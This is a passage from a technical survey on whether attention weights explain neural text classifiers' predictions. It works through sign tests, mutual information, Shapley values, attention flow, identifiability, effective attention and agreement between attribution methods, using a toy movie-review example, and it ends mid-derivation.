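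They attribute the poor result for raw attention to the missing sign, but their own follow-up suggests that this is only part of the reason:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

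Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, yet it reduced violations at least as much as adding the sign did. It must have done so by changing which token ranked first. A method with no negative scores can therefore pass the test by always ranking a supporting token first, and raw attention fails partly because it ranks the wrong token first.

One could also defend attention by saying that a weight shows how much a token matters, but not which way it pushes the prediction. On that reading, the weight on "charming" is incomplete rather than wrong. The test assumes that a positive score means the token supports the prediction. People usually read heatmaps this way, and the assumption is reasonable when a heatmap accompanies a single label, but it is an interpretation of the weights rather than a property of them.

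The test examines only one token per text, so it doesn't check the signs of the others. It sets no limit on how many violations a faithful method may have and no minimum for the importance correlation. It also counts a change in confidence of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5. If removing the top token barely changes confidence, the sign of $\Delta C$ is mostly noise, and a violation rate near 50% may mean that the token was irrelevant, not that it suppressed the prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing tokens can distort the results, and they do not conclude that the methods that failed are meaningless.

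### Does attention follow the information?

The remaining proposal is more favourable to attention, partly because it asks less of it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* sets aside the words and asks whether the encoder's vectors that get the most attention are also the most informative about the model's output. It measures this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

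$$I(H_r; \hat Y) = \sum_{h,\,y} p(h,y) \log \frac{p(h,y)}{p(h)\,p(y)}$$

$H_r$ stands for the vectors that have rank $r$ by attention, and $\hat Y$ for the output. If positive and negative predictions are equally common, and the top-ranked vectors are always of one kind for positive predictions and another for negative ones, their mutual information with $\hat Y$ is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way label. If each kind turns up equally often for both labels, it is 0.

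A single text supplies only one vector at each rank, which is too little to estimate probabilities. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang therefore pooled the vectors across a whole dataset, grouping them by rank. They sorted the vectors into between 50 and 200 clusters and, for the two-way tasks, the outputs into five, then counted how often each vector cluster occurred with each output cluster. They checked whether mutual information falls as attention falls using a weighted Kendall's τ, which counts mistakes at the top ranks most.

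They combined three encoders (a BiLSTM, a convolutional network and one that processes each word separately) with three kinds of attention, on eleven datasets that mostly match Jain and Wallace's. The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for "deep" attention, which computes its scores with several layers, and 0.45 for dot-product attention. The choice of attention formula clearly matters here, though it made little difference in Jain and Wallace's experiments. The best combination, a BiLSTM with additive attention, reached 0.92.

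Attention did badly on the BiLSTM encoder in 2019, but those results don't conflict with Wen and colleagues' because the earlier experiments compared attention with the importance of words, and a recurrent encoder can spread a word's evidence across positions. Wen and colleagues compared attention only with the encoder's vectors, and they acknowledge that a full explanation would also have to connect the output to the input.

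Some of the agreement is probably built in. If one vector gets nearly all the attention, the weighted average nearly equals that vector, and the output layer has little else to use, so the vector is bound to be informative about the output. Wen and colleagues ran two checks on what the attention layer contributes. When they froze the BiLSTM's vectors and trained new attention from scratch, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention scores and retrained everything else, τ fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70. They conclude that additive attention learns to find informative vectors. The second check supports this only if the fixed scores were unequal, because equal scores give no ranking to compare. They describe the scores as forced to a constant, which may mean that they were equal.

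They also repeated their measurements on adversarial models trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. On AG News the divergence reached 0.664, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet τ fell by only 0.05, and it fell by no more than 0.09 on any of the classification datasets. They take this as a sign that the link between attention and information is robust. But it also means that two almost completely different heatmaps can both meet the condition, so knowing that attention follows the information does not tell a reader which words to look at. Presumably each network's encoder moves the information to wherever its own attention falls.

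The condition also describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so even with a τ of 1, the top-ranked vector could be uninformative in the one review a reader wants explained. Wen and colleagues warn that the ranking is unreliable when the weights are close together. Replacing the softmax with a function that tends to give more uneven weights raised τ or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 combinations of model and dataset.

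### Can one explanation meet all the conditions?

Attention can meet these conditions at moderate thresholds. One example is a classifier that processes each word separately and always gives most of its attention to the one decisive word in each review. The original attention can serve as its own SEAT, because it matches itself in prediction and in highlighted words, and small enough changes to the weights hardly affect the output. Removing the decisive word lowers the model's confidence, so there is no violation. The top-ranked vectors are also the most informative.

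The conditions conflict if we push them to the extreme. With SEAT's ideal values of $R = \infty$ and $\alpha = 0$, a single-layer classifier has to give the same output for any set of weights. Every vector in a text must then carry the same evidence, so there is no order of informativeness for attention to follow.

Meeting one of the three lists of conditions does not guarantee meeting another. In the review with "dull" and "charming", the attention is a SEAT of itself for a small enough $R$, but it violates the sign test. Attention × gradient passes that test, but its scores of 1.2 and −0.6 cannot be attention weights, so the definition of SEAT does not apply to them. Mutual information ignores sign, because a word that reliably counts against a label is as informative about the output as one that reliably counts for it. A model could therefore rank its vectors perfectly by information and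 still highlight words that count against the label. Wen and colleagues' adversaries kept the link between attention and information, but their attention moved so far from the original that it could hardly count as similar.

The lists differ partly because they describe different things. SEAT compares one set of weights with another, the violation test compares a score with the effect of removing a token, and the information-theoretic account compares two rankings over a dataset. Only the violation test checks an individual explanation against an intervention on the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds on the same idea, defining faithfulness as agreement with the effects of interventions that training has prepared the model for. The Shapley value determines what score each token should get, but none of the three lists from 2022 does, so very different heatmaps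 can satisfy the same list.

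## Formal definitions that compute importance from axioms or algebra

Some formal definitions give every token an exact score, so under each definition a prediction has only one correct heatmap. Shapley values follow from axioms about fair division. Effective attention uses linear algebra to remove the part of the attention weights that cancels out inside the layer. Both have proofs, but some of the proofs are about quantities that have little to do with the model's prediction.

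### Sharing out the score

Lloyd Shapley published his solution in 1953 for games in which players earn something together and then have to divide it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe how it applies to text, with tokens as the players. A payoff function $v$ gives, for every set $S$ of tokens, some quality of the prediction that the model makes from those tokens alone, such as its confidence. The value $\phi_i$ of token $i$ is its share of $v(N)$, the payoff for the whole text. Four axioms describe a fair division:

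- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff for the whole text, so $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$.
- Symmetry: two tokens that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a token that never changes the payoff gets 0.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each token's value is the sum of its values under those two.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, restates Shapley's result that only one set of values meets all four axioms:

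$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \big]$$

Here $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders in which the tokens could be added, and $P_i^R$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in $R$. The Shapley value is therefore a token's average marginal contribution over all these orders.

For the toy review, let the payoff for a set of words be the score for "negative" after we remove all other words and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. "Slow" alone scores 1, "dull" 3 and "waste" 2. "Slow" and "dull" together score 2, "slow" and "waste" 1.89, and "dull" and "waste" 2.11. The full review scores 2. The table shows what each word adds in each of the six orders in which the words can be added.

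| Order of adding | slow | dull | waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, dull, waste | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| slow, waste, dull | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| dull, slow, waste | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| dull, waste, slow | −0.11 | 3 | −0.89 |
| waste, slow, dull | −0.11 | 0.11 | 2 |
| waste, dull, slow | −0.11 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.67 |

"Dull" gets the largest share, although "waste" has eight times its attention. This is mainly because "dull" comes first in two of the orders, where it has all the attention and scores 3. Once "waste" is present, adding "dull" raises the score by only 0.11. A reader who wants to know how "dull" affected the actual review's score may not care much about how it would score alone.

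Averaging over orders solves a problem with the erasure experiments. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the model outputs "negative" and 0 otherwise. Any one of the three words is enough to produce that output, so removing a single word changes nothing, and every word has a leave-one-out importance of 0. But the first word in an order gets the whole payoff, and each word comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same point about two interchangeable tokens when the model needs only one of them.

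They also contrast Shapley values with attention weights, which have many alternatives that lead to the same prediction. For a given input and payoff function there is only one set of Shapley values. But someone has to choose the payoff function, and the toy review shows how much depends on it:

| Payoff for a set of words | slow | dull | waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with rescaled weights, empty review worth 0 | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
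| Score with rescaled weights, empty review worth 1 | −0.22 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Score without rescaling | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| 1 if the verdict is "negative", otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the values add up to the difference from the empty review, which is 1. The value of an empty text is also a choice in practice. *llmSHAP* (2025), which computes Shapley values for large language models, uses the model's response to an empty input as its baseline instead of setting the baseline to 0. In the toy review, this choice determines whether "slow" counts for or against the verdict, and the choice to rescale the weights determines whether "dull" or "waste" comes first. The axioms don't settle either choice, because they apply only after the payoff is defined.

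Exact Shapley values are also impossible to calculate in practice by trying every subset of tokens, since an average IMDB review of 179 tokens has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ subsets. Researchers usually estimate the values by sampling random orders of the tokens, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the error bounds can be quite loose. Other shortcuts can break the axioms. According to *llmSHAP*, its faster sliding-window method violates both efficiency and symmetry.

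Shapley values can divide up a model's score for one text, but they don't predict how it will score another, because a word's value isn't fixed. In the toy review, "slow" and "waste" have values of 0.11 and 0.67, which add up to 0.78, but without "dull" the model would give the review a score of 1.89. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no single-layer transformer can behave like a sum of fixed token scores on texts of every length. The toy classifier shows the basic reason, since it takes an average and so gives "dull dull" the same score as "dull", whereas a sum would double it.

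### Are attention weights Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked whether attention weights are the Shapley values of some game, which would mean they satisfy the Shapley axioms. They concluded that this is impossible unless every token receives the same amount of attention.

The proof starts from efficiency, the axiom that Shapley values add up to the payoff. If attention weights are Shapley values, the payoff must therefore be the total attention. The outgoing weights of each token that attends to others sum to 1, so the token adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any set it joins, and its Shapley value should be 1. But some tokens receive more attention than others, which contradicts this. Tokens in the input layer attend to nothing, so their value should be 0, yet they receive attention.

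The conclusion is too strong. Efficiency determines the payoff only for the full set of tokens, not for smaller sets. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define the payoff for a smaller set as the attention its members *give out*, but one could equally use the attention they *receive*. In the toy review, the payoff for "slow" and "waste" would then be 0.9, and adding "waste" to any set would raise its payoff by 0.8. The Shapley values would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which are the attention weights. The same method turns any list of numbers into Shapley values, because one can define the payoff for a set as the sum of its members' numbers.

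Their parallel claim that leave-one-out importance can match the Shapley value only in degenerate cases has a similar gap. The two always match when each token adds a fixed amount. In the toy review without rescaling, for example, both give 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6.

So showing that a set of scores are Shapley values for *some* game means little unless the game's payoff measures the model's output. Attention weights usually aren't the Shapley values for such a payoff. In the toy review, for example, the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while the Shapley values are 0.11, 1.22 and 0.67. We learn this by calculating both, not from the 2021 proof. Bibal and colleagues see the proof as consistent with the weak correlations Jain and Wallace found between attention and other attributions. But the proof doesn't involve the model's output, so it can't add much to evidence about which words the output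 depends on.

### Attention flow

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's other theorem is more favourable. It concerns attention flow, which merges a transformer's many sets of weights into one score per word. Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention flow in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) because the vectors in higher layers mix information from many words, which makes the weights there hard to relate to the input.

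Abnar and Zuidema define attention flow by treating the network as a system of pipes. A pipe connects each position in a layer to every position in the layer below, and its capacity is the attention weight between the two, averaged over the heads. To account for the residual connection, they halve all the weights and add a capacity of one half between each position and the same position in the layer below. A word's attention flow is the largest amount that can pass from the final position to that word without exceeding any pipe's capacity. Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. A single path through weights of 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.1 in rollout and 0.2 in attention flow, because the narrowest pipe limits the flow.

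They tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". The table gives the average rank correlation between the final layer's scores and two other attributions. Blank-out replaces one word at a time with an unknown token and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer.

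| Score | Blank-out | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The improvement is clear on a task where one word usually decides the answer, but it nearly disappears on sentiment classification. In a small version of BERT trained on film reviews, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

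Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's theorem states that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through them. They calculate the flow once, for the whole network, so removing a token subtracts only that token's flow. The payoff for any set is therefore the sum of its members' flows. The theorem holds under this definition, but it would also hold for any other list of numbers added up in the same way.

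Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens in one layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In their example, two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 to a third position, whose only outgoing pipe also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can carry a flow of 0.5, and the two together can carry no more. If we recalculate the flow for every set of tokens, each token's Shapley value is 0.25. But a single calculation for the whole network may send all 0.5 through one token, which violates symmetry.

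Metzger and colleagues repair the theorem by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a set's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. They call the result trivial. In their example, it gives the pair a payoff of 1, twice what could flow through both together. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) instead changes the optimisation so that it has only one solution, which removes the arbitrary choice between equally large flows, and derives Shapley values from that solution. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still repeats the original claim as an established result.

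In all these versions, the payoff is the flow itself, not the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this, writing that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether it is correct. Even the link with confidence is doubtful. Suppose a classifier's prediction is computed from one final position. The attention weights leaving each position sum to 1, so the maximum total flow from the final position to the input is exactly 1 for every text, however confident the model is. In the toy review example, which has only one layer, the flow to each word is its attention weight. These flows would not change if "dull" were evidence for a positive review, because the calculation uses neither the encoder's vectors nor the label.

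Attention flow may still be a useful summary of where attention goes, and the verb experiment provides some support for it. The theorem gives no further reason to trust attention flow as an explanation of the output.

### Different weights, identical output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if one can determine them uniquely from their head's output. They argue that the weights for long texts are not identifiable.

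Take one position in one head, and let $a$ be its row of $n$ attention weights, one for each token. The head's output at this position is $aT$, where $T$ is a matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after the head's output projection. If a row of changes $\tilde a$ satisfies $\tilde a T = 0$, then

$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = aT,$$

so the new weights give exactly the same output. Such changes exist whenever some rows of $T$ are combinations of others. Projection cannot increase the number of independent rows, so if the value vectors have $d_v$ entries, $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows. The possible changes therefore form a space (the left null space of $T$) with at least $n - d_v$ dimensions.

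In BERT's base version, $d_v$ is 64, so for a text of 100 tokens there are at least 36 independent ways to change the attention weights without changing the head's output. The new weights must also sum to 1, which leaves at least 35. They can't be negative either, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so any small enough change in these directions is allowed. Infinitely many sets of valid weights therefore give the same head output, and switching between them has no effect on later layers.

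The toy review is the same problem with smaller numbers. If we treat the score as the layer's output, $T$ is a single column with the entries 1, 3 and 2. Adding $(0.4, 0.4, -0.8)$ to the weights changes the score by

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.$$

The new weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the alternative that came up earlier as a violation of exclusivity.

This derives alternative weights instead of searching for them as Jain and Wallace did, but it proves less about how different the alternatives are. A step must stop as soon as one weight reaches zero, and most weights in a long text may start close to zero. Brunner and colleagues note that if all the attention falls on one token, there may be no alternative. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the very different weights that would violate exclusivity.

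The proof also has a gap. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a transformer cannot produce every matrix of weights. It computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, so the matrix of scores for a whole text has at most as many independent rows as a key has entries. An alternative may therefore meet Brunner and colleagues' conditions even though no queries and keys could generate it. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to weights that no trained model produced. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention is more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, though still not reliably unique. They suggest using shorter keys or longer value vectors, and report that their more identifiable models classified text about as well on ten datasets.

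Identifiability matters most when the output is all one can observe. A statistician who can't recover a parameter from the data has no other way to learn it, but anyone with access to the network can read the attention weights directly. Whether those weights fail as an explanation because others would produce the same output is the old argument about exclusivity.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose to keep only the part of the weights that matters. They split $a$ into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it. The first cancels out, and they call the second effective attention:

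$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}\,a$$

With a single output score, this reduces to a multiple of the evidence $z$. For the toy review,

$$a^{\perp} = \frac{a \cdot z}{z \cdot z}\, z = \frac{2}{14}\,(1, 3, 2) \approx (0.14,\ 0.43,\ 0.29).$$

These weights again give a score of 2.0, and they rank "dull" first. They add up to 0.86, so they are not a probability distribution. Effective attention can also be negative. In the two-word review, "dull" and "charming" had evidence of 3 and −1 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so their effective attention is 0.18 and −0.06. Brunner and colleagues think the signs may contain useful information and that the usual constraints on attention weights may be unnecessary here.

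The algebra proves that two sets of weights with the same effective attention have the same output, but not that effective attention is the right one of these sets to show. The projection picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is convenient, but nothing about the model makes small weights more explanatory. In the toy review, effective attention doesn't show that the model attended mostly to "waste", because any weights that give a score of 2.0 have the same effective attention, including those that ignore "waste" completely. A real head in BERT has 64 dimensions instead of one, so more of the original pattern survives.

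In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher want weights that people can read as shares, so they require the projected weights to sum to 1 and call the result efficient attention. In the toy review, this gives each word a weight of one third. The most important word therefore depends on the definition, even when the output is the same. Attention gives the most weight to "waste", effective attention gives the most to "dull", and efficient attention weights them equally.

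Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that it can't. If three tokens have evidence of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the efficient attention is about −0.15, 0.33 and 0.82. These numbers sum to 1 and give the original score of 1.97, but they are not a probability distribution because one is negative.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether effective attention leads to different conclusions in practice. They compared it with ordinary attention in BERT models trained on five tasks, using an image classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. With effective attention, the share of maps with vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to special tokens, fell from 31.8% to 13.0% on a paraphrase task called MRPC, and from 17.6% to 14.6% on film-review sentences. BERT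 often puts large weights on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a sentence. The separator and punctuation generally received much less effective attention, while nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. Brunner and colleagues had expected the same drop for the classification token, whose final vector feeds the classifier, but Sun and Marasović did not find one.

These results should be interpreted cautiously. Effective and ordinary attention are identical in BERT for texts of up to 64 tokens, provided the value vectors are independent. Brunner and colleagues found that MRPC texts average 58 tokens, so many of the maps should not have changed. Sun and Marasović define $n$ as the *maximum* input length, so their calculation may have included the padding added to shorter texts. If it did, the projection could have spread attention onto the padding, and part of the reported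 difference would be unrelated to the words. The image classifier had also learned its categories from ordinary attention maps, which contain no negative weights.

### Weighting by the length of the vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simpler remedy, measuring each token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds to a head's output. That output is the sum $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the output projection. A token's contribution is therefore $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, which is close to zero when $f(x_j)$ is very short, even if the attention weight is large.

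In 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's separator tended to have shorter vectors where it had larger weights (rank correlation −0.69). Its large weights therefore brought in little information, which supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no smaller. In a German–English translation system, vector lengths gave better word alignments than attention weights did.

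Bibal and colleagues describe this work as an extension of effective attention, but the two methods compute different things. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the model's own weights and measure each term in the sum, while effective attention replaces the weights with others that have the same total effect. Under both methods, the separator matters less than its weights would imply. The results differ for the classification token, which Kobayashi and colleagues found to contribute little.

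In the toy review, where each term is a single number, the lengths are the products 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6. They describe the layer's computation more literally than Shapley values or effective attention do, because they measure the terms of the sum that the model actually computed. But a length has no direction, so "dull" and "charming" would get 1.2 and 0.6, with nothing to show that "charming" counted against the verdict. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can also cancel, and both would still look important. Later layers may ignore some directions, so a long vector need not affect the prediction. That probably helps explain why scoring by length did only slightly better than random scores when Liu and colleagues ran their sign test on transformers.

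## Why results under different definitions are hard to compare

The definitions covered so far give different heatmaps for the toy review of "slow", "dull" and "waste". The table compares five of these definitions using the same network, the same review and the same score of 2.0 for "negative".

| Definition of importance | slow | dull | waste | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | waste |
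| Fall in score if we delete the word and leave the other weights alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | waste |
| Fall in score if we delete the word and rescale the other weights | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | dull |
| Shapley value (average contribution over all orders, with rescaling) | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.67 | dull |
| Effective attention (the part of the weights that does not cancel out) | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.29 | dull |

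Each ranking is correct under its own definition, so no further experiment on this network could show that one of them is a mistake.

The two kinds of deletion differ because they compare a word with different things. Let $s$ be the original score. Deleting word $t$ lowers it by $a_t z_t$ if the other weights stay as they are, and by

$$\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,(z_t - s)$$

if we rescale them. The first formula compares the word's evidence with zero. The second compares it with $s$, which is the average evidence in the review, weighted by attention. "Waste" has evidence of 2 and the average is also 2, so nothing changes when the other words take over its share.

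The last three rows rank the words in the same order but measure different things. If "waste" had evidence of 2.5 instead of 2, deletion with rescaling would rank it first, while Shapley values and effective attention would still rank "dull" first.

### What each test takes for granted

Papers on faithfulness usually test some property that a good explanation should have, but which property varies by paper. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions.

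Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries rely on the *model assumption*, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption also covers explanations that are themselves models. Under it, a decision tree meant to summarise a network is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the network's.

Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search under the *prediction assumption*, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jain and Wallace's search fits this criterion only loosely, because the model itself computed only one of their two heatmaps.

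The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps depend on it, because they give each word a single number. Jacovi and Goldberg list erasure tests, including Serrano and Smith's, under this assumption.

The toy review meets the linearity assumption when deletion is done without rescaling, because deleting "slow" and "waste" together lowers the score by 1.7, the sum of their separate effects. With rescaling, it violates the assumption. Deleting "slow" alone raises the score by 0.11 and deleting "waste" alone does nothing, but deleting both leaves only "dull" and raises the score by 1.0.

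Jacovi and Goldberg state these assumptions so that others can discuss them, and leave the question of their validity to later work. The model assumption looks false as a general claim about computation, since two sorting programs can return the same list for every input but use quite different steps. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept every number in Wiegreffe and Pinter's tables and still deny that the numbers bear on faithfulness. The two sides in 2019 therefore could not settle their disagreement by checking each other's experiments.

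Researchers still use the linearity assumption for large language models. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace how a prompt influences an answer through the tokens the model generates in between. They set negative influence scores to zero, multiply the scores along each path, and add up the results. They acknowledge that this linear treatment does not approximate everything the network does, but defend it as common practice.

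Jacovi and Goldberg also object to yes-or-no verdicts, and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Anyone who looks for a counterexample can therefore expect to find one, whatever the method. Measuring the degree of faithfulness would be more informative than another refutation, but two measurements can be compared only if they come from the same test.

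### Different tasks, networks and criteria

Even papers that share an assumption have often used different tasks and models. The overview in Bibal and colleagues' survey lists 28 works that followed the two 2019 papers, 22 of them with experiments. Of those 22, 16 cover a single kind of task, and 15 include some form of text classification. Fourteen use recurrent networks and nine use transformers, but only five use both. Bibal and colleagues complain that papers often base their claims on one or two tasks they chose themselves, and that the word embeddings and the layers around the attention also differ between papers.

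The choice of task seems to affect whether attention counts as an explanation. According to the survey, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention over a single text works much like a gate, letting more or less of each vector through, so its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. In tasks with a second text, such as translation or inference between two sentences, altering the weights harmed performance much more, and the weights correlated with measures of importance. In transformers, Clark and colleagues (2019) and Vig and Belinkov (2019) found heads that attend to particular grammatical relations or parts of speech. These findings describe general patterns across inputs, so they are compatible with Jain and Wallace's results on single predictions.

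Studies also use different criteria. Serrano and Smith counted how many weights they had to erase to flip a decision. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights, while Moradi and colleagues (2021) combined three stress tests for translation, one of which makes all the weights equal. Sen and colleagues (2020) compared attention with words that people had highlighted. Even for a single network, Sun and Lu (2020) found that the match between a word's attention score and its tendency to indicate one label depended strongly on the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training.

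Two papers that both report "more faithful attention" may therefore share no measurement. Bibal and colleagues suggest that researchers should use similar embeddings and architectures. That would remove some of the variation, but the table for the toy review shows that definitions can give different results even when the network and the text are identical.

### Is agreement between methods a good test?

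Without a shared criterion, some researchers compare attention with established attribution methods. Jain and Wallace did this in their consistency test, and others followed. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, changed how a recurrent network forms its vectors, then cited the higher correlation between its attention and integrated gradients as evidence that the attention had become more faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and ask whether the established methods agree with one another.

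They compared attention with five methods:

- LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

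Neely and colleagues used two networks: DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which merges the weights across layers. Two of the datasets contain film reviews, and three contain pairs of texts for detecting entailment or duplicate questions. They trained each network three times from different random starting values and explained its predictions on 500 test texts per dataset. The table gives the average Kendall's τ, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version.

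| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On the BiLSTM, the other methods' rankings matched one another much more closely than they matched attention's. This supports Jain and Wallace's reply to the objection that irrelevant words add noise to the rankings, since noise should have lowered agreement in both comparisons. But the reply fails for DistilBERT, where the other methods' rankings matched attention's slightly more closely than they matched one another.

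The choice of standard also changes which method looks best, and even under one standard the ranking can depend on the model. If we take DeepLIFT as correct and average over the five datasets, attention comes last on the BiLSTM, with a τ of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for LIME and 0.53 for integrated gradients. On DistilBERT it comes first, with 0.22, compared with 0.08 for LIME and 0.11 for integrated gradients. The DistilBERT result doesn't show that attention explains transformers better than LIME does, nor does the BiLSTM result show that attention explains nothing.

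Agreement between methods may also reflect shared code more than a shared definition. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate Shapley values, but their average correlation on DistilBERT was only 0.09, while Grad-SHAP's correlation with integrated gradients was 0.48. If both SHAP methods estimate the same quantity, at least one estimates it badly. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two SHAP methods are not interchangeable.

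Attention's agreement with the other methods also didn't depend much on whether the network needed attention to be accurate. Giving every vector the same weight hardly affected the BiLSTM's accuracy on any dataset, but it lowered DistilBERT's from 77.9% to 59.9% on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Average agreement was still almost the same for both networks.

In a later paper on the same experiments, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show that methods can produce similar heatmaps even when their correlation is low. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", almost all the methods highlighted "technically" and their heatmaps look broadly alike, yet the average τ was 0.01. As Jain and Wallace had suspected, differences in how methods rank the unimportant words can lower the correlation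 even when they agree on the important ones. An obvious fix is to compare only the top few words, but according to Neely and colleagues, other researchers have had mixed results with it.

They also doubt that there is one ideal ranking for every method to find. If two words in a pair of sentences together create a contradiction, it isn't clear which should rank higher. Several rankings could then be equally faithful, and methods that each found a different one would still look unreliable.

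*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) interprets similar results differently. It suggests that complex models may be harder to explain correctly, so methods produce "differently false" explanations. Low correlations are compatible with both readings. In the toy review, the second reading doesn't apply because every score is exact, yet the rankings from deletion with and without rescaling have a τ of only 0.33. For a large network, nobody has exact scores to check against.

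Agreement between rankings is a good test when one of them is known to be right, for example because researchers built the data so that only certain features could matter. Otherwise, Neely and colleagues recommend other diagnostic tests. In 2022 they added that people should check whether explanations match human intuition in the particular case. This is sensible advice for choosing a helpful display, but the check measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness.

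### Exact formulas for a one-layer network

Correlations show that methods differ but not why. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the scores of several methods from the parameters of a small transformer. It has one attention layer with several heads and a linear output. Only the weights for the classification token's query affect the prediction. With a single head, the output is

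$$f = \sum_t a_t z_t, \qquad z_t = W_\ell v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the token's value vector and $W_\ell$ the output layer. This is the formula for the toy review, with $z_t$ again the evidence at position $t$. With several heads, the output is the average over heads, and so is the gradient.

Let $x_t$ be the token's embedding, $W_v$ and $W_k$ the matrices that turn it into a value and a key, $q$ the query and $m$ the number of entries in a key. The gradient is

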